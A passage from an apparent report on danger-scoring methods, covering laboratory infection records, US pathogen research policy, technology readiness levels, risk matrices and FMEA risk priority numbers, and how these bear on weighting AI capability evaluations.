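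Even a perfect count of workers wouldn't show how well the groups guide precautions. Laboratories take stricter precautions with Group 4 viruses because they are in Group 4, so a low infection rate could mean that the precautions work, that the viruses are hard to catch in a laboratory, or that the precautions are stricter than necessary. A better test would compare laboratories that do the same work with the same microbe under different rules. Disagreements between national lists might allow this comparison, although laboratories in different countries differ in other ways.

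Most of the infections had causes that a risk group doesn't measure. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, and 7% to needlestick injuries. These findings support WHO's decision to give more attention to procedures and training.

The largest escape also shows how much the scale of the work matters. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella*, reportedly after using expired disinfectant. The review links the escape to 10,528 infections, about 34 times as many as all the laboratory infections it counted. Regulators generally put the main disease-causing types of *Brucella* in Group 3. WHO's old definition of that group describes a low risk to the community because the microbes don't normally pass from person to person. The outbreak didn't require that kind of spread because the factory exposed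 so many people directly.

### How complete the records are

Blacksell and colleagues relied on published reports, which they warn may be only "the tip of the iceberg". *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the same researchers, extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections in 250 reports. Three extra years probably don't account for most of that increase, so the total seems to depend heavily on how researchers search. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes every earlier list of such events as incomplete, partly because the original case studies rely on self-reporting.

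Infection records are more informative when the number of workers is known. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that the US government had approved 10,639 people to work with select agents in 2010, and that laboratories reported 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, none of them fatal. If the workforce was about the same size throughout, that is roughly 1.5 infections per 10,000 workers a year. But this rate combines microbes from several risk groups, so it can't show whether the groups are in the right order.

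Canada requires its regulated laboratories to report incidents. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. Few exposures made anyone ill. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, describe nine infections, six of them from *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Most of the people who fell ill were well educated and had years of experience, so training and seniority don't prevent every accident.

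Counting only illnesses would miss most of the Canadian exposures. Near misses are much more common than illnesses, so a regulator can learn from them sooner if people report them honestly.

### Names and functions

A list of species is easy to use, but a species name can cover very different microbes. *E. coli* includes K-12, a harmless strain that biologists use routinely, and O157:H7, which infected six people in the cases that Blacksell and colleagues reviewed. Regulators can add exceptions for particular strains, but only those that somebody has already studied.

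Genetic engineering makes the problem harder, because an engineered organism may contain sequences from several sources and have no obvious parent. In such cases, NIH advises researchers to consider the risk groups of all the sources, perhaps beginning with the highest, and then what each sequence does. It also warns that a combination may be more dangerous than any of its parts. The formula for chemical mixtures can miss such interactions too.

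The National Research Council concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that it would not be feasible in the foreseeable future for regulators to judge an organism's danger by its genetic sequence rather than its name. Scientists couldn't reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease, because that depends on the host and on interactions among many genes. Select agent status also depends on policy judgements that can't be read from a sequence, such as how worried the government is about an attack.

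The council suggested a more modest use of sequences, in which a classification system could compare a new sequence with those of known select agents to determine whether it falls under the same legal restrictions. This would clarify the list's boundaries without predicting what an unfamiliar organism would do. The council also discussed a "yellow flag" that would prompt a review of a sequence without automatically restricting anything.

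Biology has advanced a great deal since 2010, so the council's view of what scientists can predict may be out of date. But its distinction between recognising something similar to a known danger and predicting a new one still matters. A list works fairly well for recognising similarities to known dangers, but applying a rule about functions also requires predicting new ones.

### A framework that ranked capabilities

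*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 US National Academies study for the Department of Defense, ranked capabilities instead of organisms. These capabilities were things a person could do with biotechnology, such as recreating a known virus or making an existing bacterium more dangerous. The study is therefore a closer precedent for scoring AI than the risk groups are.

The committee assessed each capability on four factors.

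| Factor | What the committee considered |
|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How easy and expensive it is to use, and how fast it is improving |
| Usability as a weapon | How many people it could harm, and how predictable the results would be |
| Requirements of actors | What expertise, resources and organisation an attacker would need |
| Potential for mitigation | How well others could prevent, recognise, trace and respond to an attack |

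A single danger grade would hide the differences between these factors. Severity includes the number of possible casualties. What actors need to carry out an attack is close to what an evaluator must know to estimate uplift. Mitigation depends on the rest of society, so a capability could become less worrying if hospitals got better at detecting an attack.

The committee gave each capability a level of concern on each factor, then ranked the capabilities overall by expert judgement rather than a weighted sum. An outsider therefore can't recalculate the ranking after changing one judgement, or work out exactly why one capability came above another.

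Three capabilities ranked highest: recreating known disease-causing viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and engineering microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body. The first two ranked high largely because the technology was comparatively usable, and the third because it was unfamiliar and might be hard to counter. Creating an entirely new pathogen ranked lower because it was so difficult, though a ranking by severity alone could easily have put it near the top.

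Difficulty can change quickly, so the committee also identified the obstacles that held each capability back and the developments that might remove them. Later assessors can watch for those developments and reconsider a capability's ranking if one of its obstacles disappears.

The committee considered what attackers could do but didn't assess who intended to do it, so its ranking isn't an estimate of risk. The framework organises expert opinion usefully, but its predictive validity is unknown because biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check the ranking against a long record, the way researchers checked CVSS.

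### US rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent US policy on dangerous pathogen research also focuses on what the research could produce. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, and NIH began suspending or ending funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a pathogen more harmful. NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 28, announced a new government-wide policy under the same order.

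The new policy defines its funding ban by outcomes. According to *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, the ban covers research that seeks or achieves certain outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving them, if they could seriously harm society. It applies to federally funded work at home and abroad. Research that might fall under the ban can still be eligible for funding, but only after extra review by the institution, the government and an independent body.

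A ban on outcomes can cover microbes that aren't on any list, and it doesn't restrict harmless work just because a microbe has an alarming name. But reviewers have to predict an experiment's result, and the experiment may be worth doing precisely because nobody knows the result. Two panels could reasonably disagree about whether a risk is "substantial", but they would rarely disagree about whether a microbe is on a list.

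NIH is also rewriting its general safety rules. Its current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so work on an unmodified virus can fall outside them even if a slightly altered version would be covered. The new policy would extend to natural microbes that cause human disease, according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* says the policy would cover all biohazards while cutting red tape for low-risk research. The current guidelines still apply because the draft is open for comment until October 19, 2026, according to NIH's *News & Announcements*.

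## What do technology readiness levels measure, and do they predict project trouble?

Technology readiness levels grade how well proven a technology is, from an observed principle at Level 1 to a system that has worked in real use at Level 9. Engineers have used them for decades and have some records of how well the levels predicted project trouble.

### Nine levels, from a principle to a working system

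NASA developed the technology readiness scale because research teams often failed to hand their inventions over to later missions. According to Héder's *From NASA to EU* (2017), the agency's managers compared failed handovers with successful ones and found that the successful projects had first brought their technology close to flight readiness. Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen then described seven readiness levels in *The NASA technology push towards future space mission systems* (1988). John Mankins, also at NASA, added two more at the top and later defined all nine in a white paper, *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995).

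The table gives his definitions in plainer words and uses an imaginary aircraft radio to illustrate the scale. The radio example expands on one in *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

| Level | What people have shown | The radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle | Physicists report that a new material responds to very weak signals |
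| 2 | A possible application | Engineers propose a radio that uses the material |
| 3 | The critical function, through analysis and experiments | Calculations and tests of a single circuit support the idea |
| 4 | Components working together in a laboratory | The main circuits work together on a bench |
| 5 | Components working together in a relevant environment | Hand-built versions of all the basic parts, wired together on plywood, work as a radio |
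| 6 | A model or prototype working in a relevant environment | A complete generic model works in a laboratory demonstration |
| 7 | A prototype working in space | A nearly final radio works aboard a substitute aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system passing its tests | The final radio works in the intended cockpit, alongside the other equipment |
| 9 | The finished system working on real missions | The radio works through several missions |

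A technology can take years to move up the scale. GAO reports that Ford's voice controls for car windows and radios spent about ten years at Levels 3 to 5. They reached Level 8 in 1995, two years after Ford linked them to a particular car, and Level 9 on the 1999 Jaguar.

### A level applies to one environment

A technology can drop to a lower readiness level when it moves to a new setting. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, part of the agency's engineering handbook, tells assessors to put proven equipment back to Level 5, at least initially, if its environment and the system around it have changed. Equipment that was at Level 9 may get a 6 or 7 if the new use turns out to be close enough to the old one. An unaltered pump that has worked for years on a satellite would therefore start again at about Level 5 on a Mars lander. Upgrades also need a new rating. Mankins explains that a new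 engine for a rocket that already flies gets whatever level the engine's own tests support.

The level a project needs also depends on the component. Héder writes that under the original NASA scheme, electronic circuits could go on a mission after ground tests at Level 5, while propulsion systems needed at least Level 6 and preferably Level 7. He says users outside the space industry have completely lost this distinction.

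### Immature technologies and late weapons

GAO's 1999 report is the best-known test of whether the levels predict trouble. GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies to work out what level each had reached when it entered a product or weapons programme. Nineteen came from five US military programmes, and four came from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. The table shows the four products for which GAO gives cost and schedule results.

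| Product | Levels of its key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

The pattern is striking, but it rests on four products that differ in more than readiness. Both troubled products are Army weapons, while the other two come from companies that GAO chose because they were good at developing products quickly. The Pentagon also launches its programmes earlier in the development process than these companies do, so an Army programme starts with less mature technology and has more time to overrun. GAO notes that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace added to its problems. The managers also assigned the readiness levels after they knew which projects had gone badly.

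The evidence from within the Comanche programme is more convincing, because its technologies shared a customer and a budget. The rotor and engine started at Level 5 and caused few problems. The infrared sensor and the integrated avionics started at Level 3, contributed to the overruns, and still hadn't passed Level 5 about ten years later. Two other military programmes, a submarine and an amphibious vehicle, had started mostly with technologies at Level 6 or above, and both were within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates. That suggests the Army's troubles didn't arise simply because the customer was military, though GAO considered it too early to count those two programmes' figures as results.

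### Delays in 28 NASA programmes

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared readiness with delay in 28 NASA programmes. They measured delay as a percentage of the original schedule, so a four-year project that takes six years has slipped by 50%. They also fitted a curve to the averages:

Average delay = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

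A result of 1 means a delay of 100%. Under this formula, each extra level cuts the expected delay by about 43%.

| Level at the start | Average delay | Delay according to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

Dubos and colleagues report that the curve accounts for 94% of the variation, but this refers to the five averages, not the 28 programmes. A curve with two adjustable constants can usually follow five falling points closely. Individual programmes varied much more. At every level, at least one finished almost on time, while a second curve, fitted to the worst cases, gives a delay of about 209% at Level 4 and 21% at Level 8. Delays at low levels are therefore harder to predict as well as longer on average.

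The largest drop in the averages is between Levels 5 and 6. This fits GAO's advice, which Dubos and colleagues endorse, to keep technologies below Level 6 or 7 out of new programmes. But each level had only about six programmes, so an extra slip of 60 percentage points in one programme would have raised its level's average by about 10 percentage points.

The delays also depend on how realistic the original schedule was. A programme with immature technology can finish on time if its schedule is generous, and Dubos and colleagues suspect that this is why some did. Their figures therefore partly measure how far planners underestimated the work.

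Neither study can fully separate the effects of immature technology from those of ambition. A team that wants a helicopter with unprecedented sensors has to use immature technology, and it will probably also face changing requirements and tight limits on weight. A low level is still a warning of delay, whatever the cause. But GAO also recommends that programmes wait until their key technologies reach about Level 7, and waiting helps only if immaturity itself causes the trouble. That is plausible, given the comparison within the Comanche programme and GAO's account of programme managers who had to invent a technology while building a product around it.

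### Judgement calls and untested combinations

NASA and other organisations now use technology readiness levels to make multimillion-dollar decisions, although engineers have long complained about the levels. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) studied these complaints systematically in *Technology readiness levels*, beginning with interviews of 19 employees at seven organisations. Interviews can uncover difficulties that project records leave out, but 19 interviews can't show how often each difficulty leads to a bad decision.

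Some of the difficulties are in the definitions. NASA warns that engineers from different fields use the same terms differently, and that an environment may be relevant to one application and irrelevant to another. GAO's radio, for example, reaches Level 6 in a laboratory, but Mankins's definition requires a relevant environment, so the two agree only if the laboratory reproduces the flight conditions that matter. Even with clear definitions, someone has to judge whether equipment is close enough to the final design to count as a prototype, and a manager who needs Level 6 to get funding has a reason to be generous. GAO had each technology's own managers choose the level, so its results can't show whether outside assessors would have agreed.

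Integration is another difficulty. Under NASA's rule, a system takes the level of its least mature part, so one Level 2 component puts the whole system at Level 2. If nobody has assembled the parts yet, the system's level is lower still, and engineers have to judge by how much. Integration caused trouble on the Comanche, whose contractor struggled to get the avionics modules to work at the same time within the limits on size and weight.

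The rule also gives a system with one part at Level 2 the same level as a system with twenty such parts, so the level doesn't show how much work remains. It also doesn't show how hard the next step will be. One technology at Level 4 might need a year of routine engineering to advance, while another might need a scientific breakthrough. *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty* (Mankins, 1998) proposed a separate measure of this difficulty, and NASA's handbook now tells assessors to judge it along with the current level.

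### How far apart are the levels?

The cost of reaching the next level varies greatly. Mankins expected Level 4 to cost several times as much to reach as Level 3, Level 5 several times as much as Level 4, and Level 8 typically to cost the most. Héder cites a Boeing scientist who found in 2008 that most of the company's projects reached Level 6, two-thirds of the way up the scale, before committing 10% of their total funds.

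In *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, Conrow (2011) tries to estimate better numbers for the levels. He points out that the usual numbers, 1 to 9, are ordinal, so they show the order of the levels but not the distances between them. If those distances are unequal, an average of the usual numbers can be badly misleading.

Suppose it costs $1 million to bring a component from Level 4 to Level 5, and each further step costs three times as much as the one before, so the steps to Levels 6, 7 and 8 cost $3 million, $9 million and $27 million. Project A has one component at Level 4 and one at Level 8, while Project B has two at Level 6. Both projects average Level 6, but bringing every component to Level 8 would cost $40 million for A and $72 million for B. NASA's rule would put A at Level 4 and B at Level 6. Those ratings are also a poor guide to the remaining cost, though A's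 does show that it contains an immature component.

It may be impossible to find one set of numbers that works for every technology. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) note in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* that the size of the steps between levels can vary between technologies. For instance, a new algorithm may cost little to copy into a finished product once it works, whereas a new rocket engine needs expensive tests at every stage.

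Averaging also affects the study of 28 NASA programmes. Dubos and colleagues gave each programme a single level by averaging its components' levels, weighted by cost, and rounding down. A spacecraft with 90% of its budget in components at Level 8 and 10% in a component at Level 3 would average 7.5 and count as Level 7. Under NASA's rule, which uses the lowest component level, it would be at Level 3. If the cheap component held up the launch, the delay would be recorded as a problem with mature technology. Dubos and colleagues considered using the lowest level but wanted to reflect how much each component mattered. Their results are therefore evidence that a cost-weighted average roughly predicts delay, but they don't test the rule in NASA's handbook.

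### Readiness levels for AI

Researchers have adapted the scale to AI. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), by Lavin and colleagues, adds a Level 0 for work that consists mostly of reading, mathematics and finding out what data a project will need. To leave Level 0, a team must state its principles, hypotheses and research plans, and how ready its data is. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) adapts the levels to autonomous spacecraft and lists other variants for algorithms, manufacturing and commercialisation.

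Héder would probably approve of this tailoring. He criticises the European Union for applying the NASA scale to its whole research programme, from nanotechnology to communications, starting in 2014. He predicts that the scale will cause confusion and abuse without guides for each field. Hardly any of the projects had finished when he wrote, so he had no figures to test the prediction.

A newer example is *RAIL* (2026), an automatic classifier that uses written descriptions to assign AI technologies to one of nine readiness levels. It builds on an observation by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who plotted the readiness of AI technologies against their generality and found that a narrow version of a technology can be at the top of the scale while a more general version is still basic research. That observation still holds, though their 2021 ratings of particular systems are now mostly of historical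 interest.

In 1999, Ford's voice controls were at Level 9 for operating a car's windows and radio, while a machine that could follow any spoken request was still a research problem. So "speech recognition is at Level 9" would have had no definite meaning unless somebody specified whose speech, in what surroundings and for what purpose. *RAIL* deals with this by fixing the scope first and then giving a single level. The result is easier to use than a chart, but only for readers who know what scope the classifier assumed. A classifier that works from descriptions may also repeat any exaggeration in them.

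When two neighbouring levels both seem plausible, *RAIL* assigns the lower one. For spacecraft this is cautious, because overrating a component leads to delays and failures. For a dangerous capability, the cautious choice would be the higher level, since underrating it could leave people unprepared. Under the GHS, classifiers similarly assume that a chemical ingredient known only by its category is near the toxic end of the range.

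### Readiness, likelihood and severity

Readiness can help an evaluator estimate how likely someone is to succeed in using a capability for harm. An AI system that breaks into one simplified test network has shown something like Level 4 readiness, much less than a system that helps ordinary users break into many well-defended networks. NASA's rule about changed environments also applies here, because success in one setting may not carry over to another. For example, the virus studies Musheno describes found that AI had a large effect on written protocols but no significant effect in the laboratory.

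The readiness level at which a capability becomes dangerous depends on the attacker. A fraudster can make money from a message that fools one person in a thousand, so a tool that an engineer would call a crude prototype may be good enough for him. Someone who gets only one attempt at an attack would need a more reliable tool. A single cut-off for all misuse would therefore make little sense, just as NASA didn't require the same level for circuits and engines. Besides readiness, the likelihood of misuse depends on who has access to the capability and whether they want to use it.

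Technology readiness levels don't measure severity. A tool that writes scam messages could be at Level 9 while a tool that designs new pathogens is at Level 3. If an evaluator used these levels as weights, the scam tool would count three times as much, although the pathogen tool could lead to far more deaths. If the pathogen tool advanced to Level 9, an outbreak would become more likely but no deadlier. In the weighted sum, readiness should therefore adjust the success rate pᵢ to account for real conditions that the test left out. The weight wᵢ has to come from a separate judgement of how bad the harm would be.

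## Can severity levels be added up or used as weights?

Experts usually rate the severity of a potential harm as a level, such as "low" or "critical". To use these levels in a weighted sum, someone has to assign a number to each. The order of the levels limits that choice only slightly, since scoring "low" as 1 and "critical" as 2 preserves the order as well as scoring them 1 and 1,000.

### Relabelling the levels

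The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing information. Lengths can be converted from metres to feet, which multiplies them all by a constant. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that keeps the order, so three levels can be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 500. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, Stevens argued that people should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate numbering. For an ordinal scale, the median passes this test because the middle item stays in the middle, but the average does not pass.

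Later theorists made the rule more exact. Robinson (1965) restated it in set theory and proved more general versions of Stevens's results. *Representational Measurement Theory* reviews 50 years of work on adapting the models behind physical measurement to psychology. For danger levels, the rule means that a conclusion should still hold after any relabelling that keeps the levels in order.

The ranking of these two imaginary AI models fails that test.

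| Model | Success on low-danger tasks | Success on critical tasks | Score with weights 1 and 2 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If a critical task has weight w and a low-danger task has weight 1, A scores 0.9 + 0.1w and B scores 0.3 + 0.3w. The scores are equal when w is 3, and A ranks higher below that and B above it. The labels "low" and "critical" are consistent with a weight on either side of 3, so we can't tell from them which model is more dangerous. A third model that completed 95% of the low-danger tasks and 40% of the critical ones would rank above both with any positive weights, so we could rank it first without assigning numbers to the levels.

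Chemists avoid this problem when they add up the ingredients of a mixture because their weights come from measured doses, but the constants in the CVSS formula have no such basis.

*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes a US Army scheme with the same weakness. The scheme numbers likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, and its scores work out as 0.4 times likelihood plus 0.6 times consequence. A "highly likely" catastrophe scores 4.0, just above an "almost certain" serious loss at 3.8. Swapping the weights would reverse the order, with scores of 4.0 and 4.2. Wall found no explanation for the numbering or the weights.

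### What a risk matrix loses

The Army scheme is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or grade, usually from green for low risk to red for high risk. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique, shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

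One problem is that very different risks end up with the same grade. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu put twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood into a matrix and calculated each infection's risk as frequency times severity. The infections in the "low" category had risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Raters can lose further information by avoiding the ends of a scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4.

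A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, which adds up to 840 ounces (more than 50 pounds) a week, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the first leak gets the lower risk grade because each spill counts as negligible in severity.

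Better design can't remove all such errors. Hazards with the same risk lie on a curve, because a higher likelihood offsets a lower severity, while the borders between cells are straight lines. Cox therefore asked how much a matrix could still get right. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green one.
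- **Betweenness:** a small rise in likelihood and severity can't take a hazard straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** cells that cover the same very high risks are all red, and cells that cover the same very low risks are all green. Cells in between may break this rule.

Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The bottom row and left column are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

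Even this matrix ranks some hazards in the wrong order. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and each has three equal bands. A hazard with the maximum severity of 1 and a likelihood of 0.3 has a risk of 0.3 and is green. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.4 has a risk of 0.16 and is yellow. The matrix colours the worst possible outcome green whenever its likelihood is in the bottom third, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding rare catastrophes. Many other matrices are less consistent. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers in one review had matrices with inconsistent colours, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

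Cox's most alarming result is that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than a coin toss when more severe hazards are less frequent. Suppose frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, risk is frequency times severity, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65 and a risk of 0.065. It is rated medium because its frequency is high and its severity is low. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, although its risk is about 0.14. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

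Real hazards often follow a weaker version of this pattern, since people work hardest to prevent the worst ones. The blood infections did, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. But the matrix put the real infections in roughly the right order, and Vatanpour and colleagues found reversals only after adding four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. The test was limited, because none of the real infections was in the high or very high categories. They recommend keeping risk matrices, but using them to inform decisions rather than to make them. The use of matrices is still spreading, for example to weather warnings. Taggart and Wilke (2025) warn in *Warnings based on risk matrices* that the results there could be perverse.

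### Multiplying three ratings

Engineers have long used a similar score to decide which possible product faults to fix first. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often the cause occurs, and for how hard it is to detect in advance. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

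The ratings can be combined in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, shows that as many as 24 combinations can share one RPN. He lists 15 that have an RPN of 360. At one extreme is a safety hazard that affects about one vehicle in three without warning, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching at the design stage. At the other is a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common but can't be caught at that stage.

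The order of the scores can also depend on where the numbering starts. A failure rated 2, 10 and 10 has an RPN of 200, which ranks it above one rated 5, 6 and 6, with an RPN of 180. If the same ten levels were numbered from 0 to 9, the same failures would score 81 and 100, and their order would reverse.

As a partial safeguard, the old method required engineers to pay attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). In 2019 the US car industry group AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, went further and published a handbook that replaced the RPN with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). The tables give a high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection scores. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection, according to slides by AIAG's director of quality products (Gray (2019),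 in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*).

*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares two failures with the same RPN of 120. The first, rated 10, 6 and 2, threatens life but is easy to detect. Customers would hardly notice the second, rated 2, 6 and 10, but engineers would probably miss it. Under Action Priority, the first gets a high priority and the second a low one. High priority means the team must improve the design or process, or record a strong reason why existing measures are enough, while low priority requires no action.

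Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings. Acting on every high and medium priority required about as much work as acting on every RPN of 100 or more. The tables therefore save effort only if a team acts only on high priorities, but they direct more of the effort towards severe failures. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, introduced the action priority method, but Barsalou notes that it still lets engineers use the RPN.

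### When rough scores work

Wheeler calls the RPN "utter and complete nonsense" and tells people who have used it successfully that they are deluding themselves. Stevens thought banning averages of ordinal ratings would serve no good purpose, because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the gaps between levels are unequal. Some statisticians reject his rules more firmly. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to statistical software that relies on his categories, because they say such software ignores both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis.

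The best evidence for crude scores comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). A "proper" linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to best predict a known outcome, such as a graduate student's grades. An "improper" one takes its weights from a cruder source, such as intuition, or counts everything equally. Dawes presents evidence that even improper models predict such outcomes better than experts' intuition does. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, an earlier talk by Dawes, reviewed cases in which models with random weights outperformed human judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

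One of his examples predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, according to Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of Dawes, which says that a formula with equal weights is likely to predict new cases about as well as a regression model that was optimal for the original sample. Unlike fitted weights, equal weights aren't influenced by accidents of that sample.

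This is a good reason to prefer a simple score to an expert's overall impression, but a weaker reason to trust a particular set of danger weights. Dawes could compare predictions with actual grades, whereas nobody has a long record of AI-assisted catastrophes. Equal weights also require putting the predictors on a comparable scale first. That is easy enough for test scores, but people disagree about how to do it for harms.

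Weights also matter much less when the scores being combined rise and fall together. Suppose three AI models complete 20%, 50% and 80% of low-danger tasks and 10%, 30% and 60% of critical ones. They rank in the same order with any positive weights. General improvements in AI may well produce this pattern, and a rough score would then be good enough for ranking. Models A and B are harder to rank because each is better at a different kind of task, so their order depends on the weights. Safeguards that block only critical tasks could easily produce such a pair.

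### Asking for ratios

One fix is to ask experts for ratios directly. Stevens describes how researchers measured loudness this way, by asking listeners how many times as loud one tone was as another. He considered the resulting sone scale a true ratio scale, within the limits of error.

A panel could do the same for harms. It might choose a reference, such as an attack that shuts down one hospital's computers for a day, and give it a weight of 1. Panel members would then say how many such attacks would be as bad as each of the other harms. If they put a week-long regional blackout at 50 and a deadly epidemic at 10,000, their answers imply that the epidemic is 200 times as bad as the blackout. The organisers can check this by asking the panel to compare those two harms directly. If the panel says the epidemic is 5 times as bad, its numbers can't be treated as ratios and shouldn't be used as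 weights.

Dioxin factors already use a reference compound in this way, though toxicologists can check them against laboratory data. Conrow also tried to replace the evenly spaced labels of technology readiness levels with more realistic distances. Ratios between harms are harder to set because they depend partly on values. Wall argues that a risk score must include how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, as well as its likelihood and size. Two careful panels could therefore give different ratios without either being mistaken.

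### Levels that stand for multiples

Another fix keeps the levels but makes each one stand for a fixed multiple of the quantity below it, usually ten times. Adding two levels then multiplies the quantities they stand for. For instance, if likelihood level −2 means a 1% chance and severity level 3 means 1,000 deaths, the sum is 1, which stands for 10 expected deaths. Stevens allowed logarithms only for ratio scales, so this works only if each level stands for a real quantity. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands that are purely qualitative, semi-quantitative or fully quantitative, but bands with only names, such as "minor" and "severe", can't be added this way.

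Vatanpour and colleagues made each step in severity a tenfold increase for the blood infections. HIV had a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of 0.000001, while hepatitis G had a severity of 10 and a frequency of 0.01. Multiplying severity by frequency gives both a risk of 0.1. The frequencies came from data, but the severities came from judgement. If each step had been a hundredfold increase instead, HIV's risk would have been 10,000 times that of hepatitis G.

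Levels of this kind also can't be added to find the combined severity of several hazards. Two hazards that each cause 1,000 expected deaths are both at level 3, and together they cause 2,000, which is about level 3.3. Adding their levels would give 6, or a million deaths. An evaluator with many tasks therefore has to convert the levels back into ordinary numbers, such as expected deaths, before adding them.

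### Keeping the parts separate

People can also report the ratings without combining them, as CVSS does by publishing a vector alongside each score. Wheeler suggests a three-digit code for engineering failures that lists severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection in that order, each rated from 1 to 5, so all 125 combinations have distinct codes. But he also sorts failures by the code, which reintroduces a strong assumption about weights, namely that any difference in severity outweighs the other two ratings. A failure coded 511 ranks above one coded 455, although the first almost never happens and is easy to catch, while the second is nearly as severe, very common and almost impossible to detect.

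A decision table can handle such cases individually. In the car industry's tables, a failure with a severity of 8 gets a low priority if its occurrence rating is 1, however hard it is to detect. People can change one entry without affecting the others, as they can in the SSVC decision tree for software flaws. For AI, a table might require extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of critical tasks, whatever its other results. That rule would apply to Model B but not Model A, whether "critical" was labelled 4 or 400.

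*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) presents a way to rank failures directly from qualitative ratings, without arbitrarily converting them to numbers. The method suits teams that need a ranking and have too many combinations to judge one by one.

### Trying every weight that keeps the order

An evaluator who still wants a weighted sum can check which conclusions hold for all reasonable weights. With three levels, let L, M and C be a model's success rates on low-danger, moderate and critical tasks. Any weights that keep the order can be written as a, a + b and a + b + c, where none of the three numbers is negative. The score is then:

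S = a × (L + M + C) + b × (M + C) + c × C

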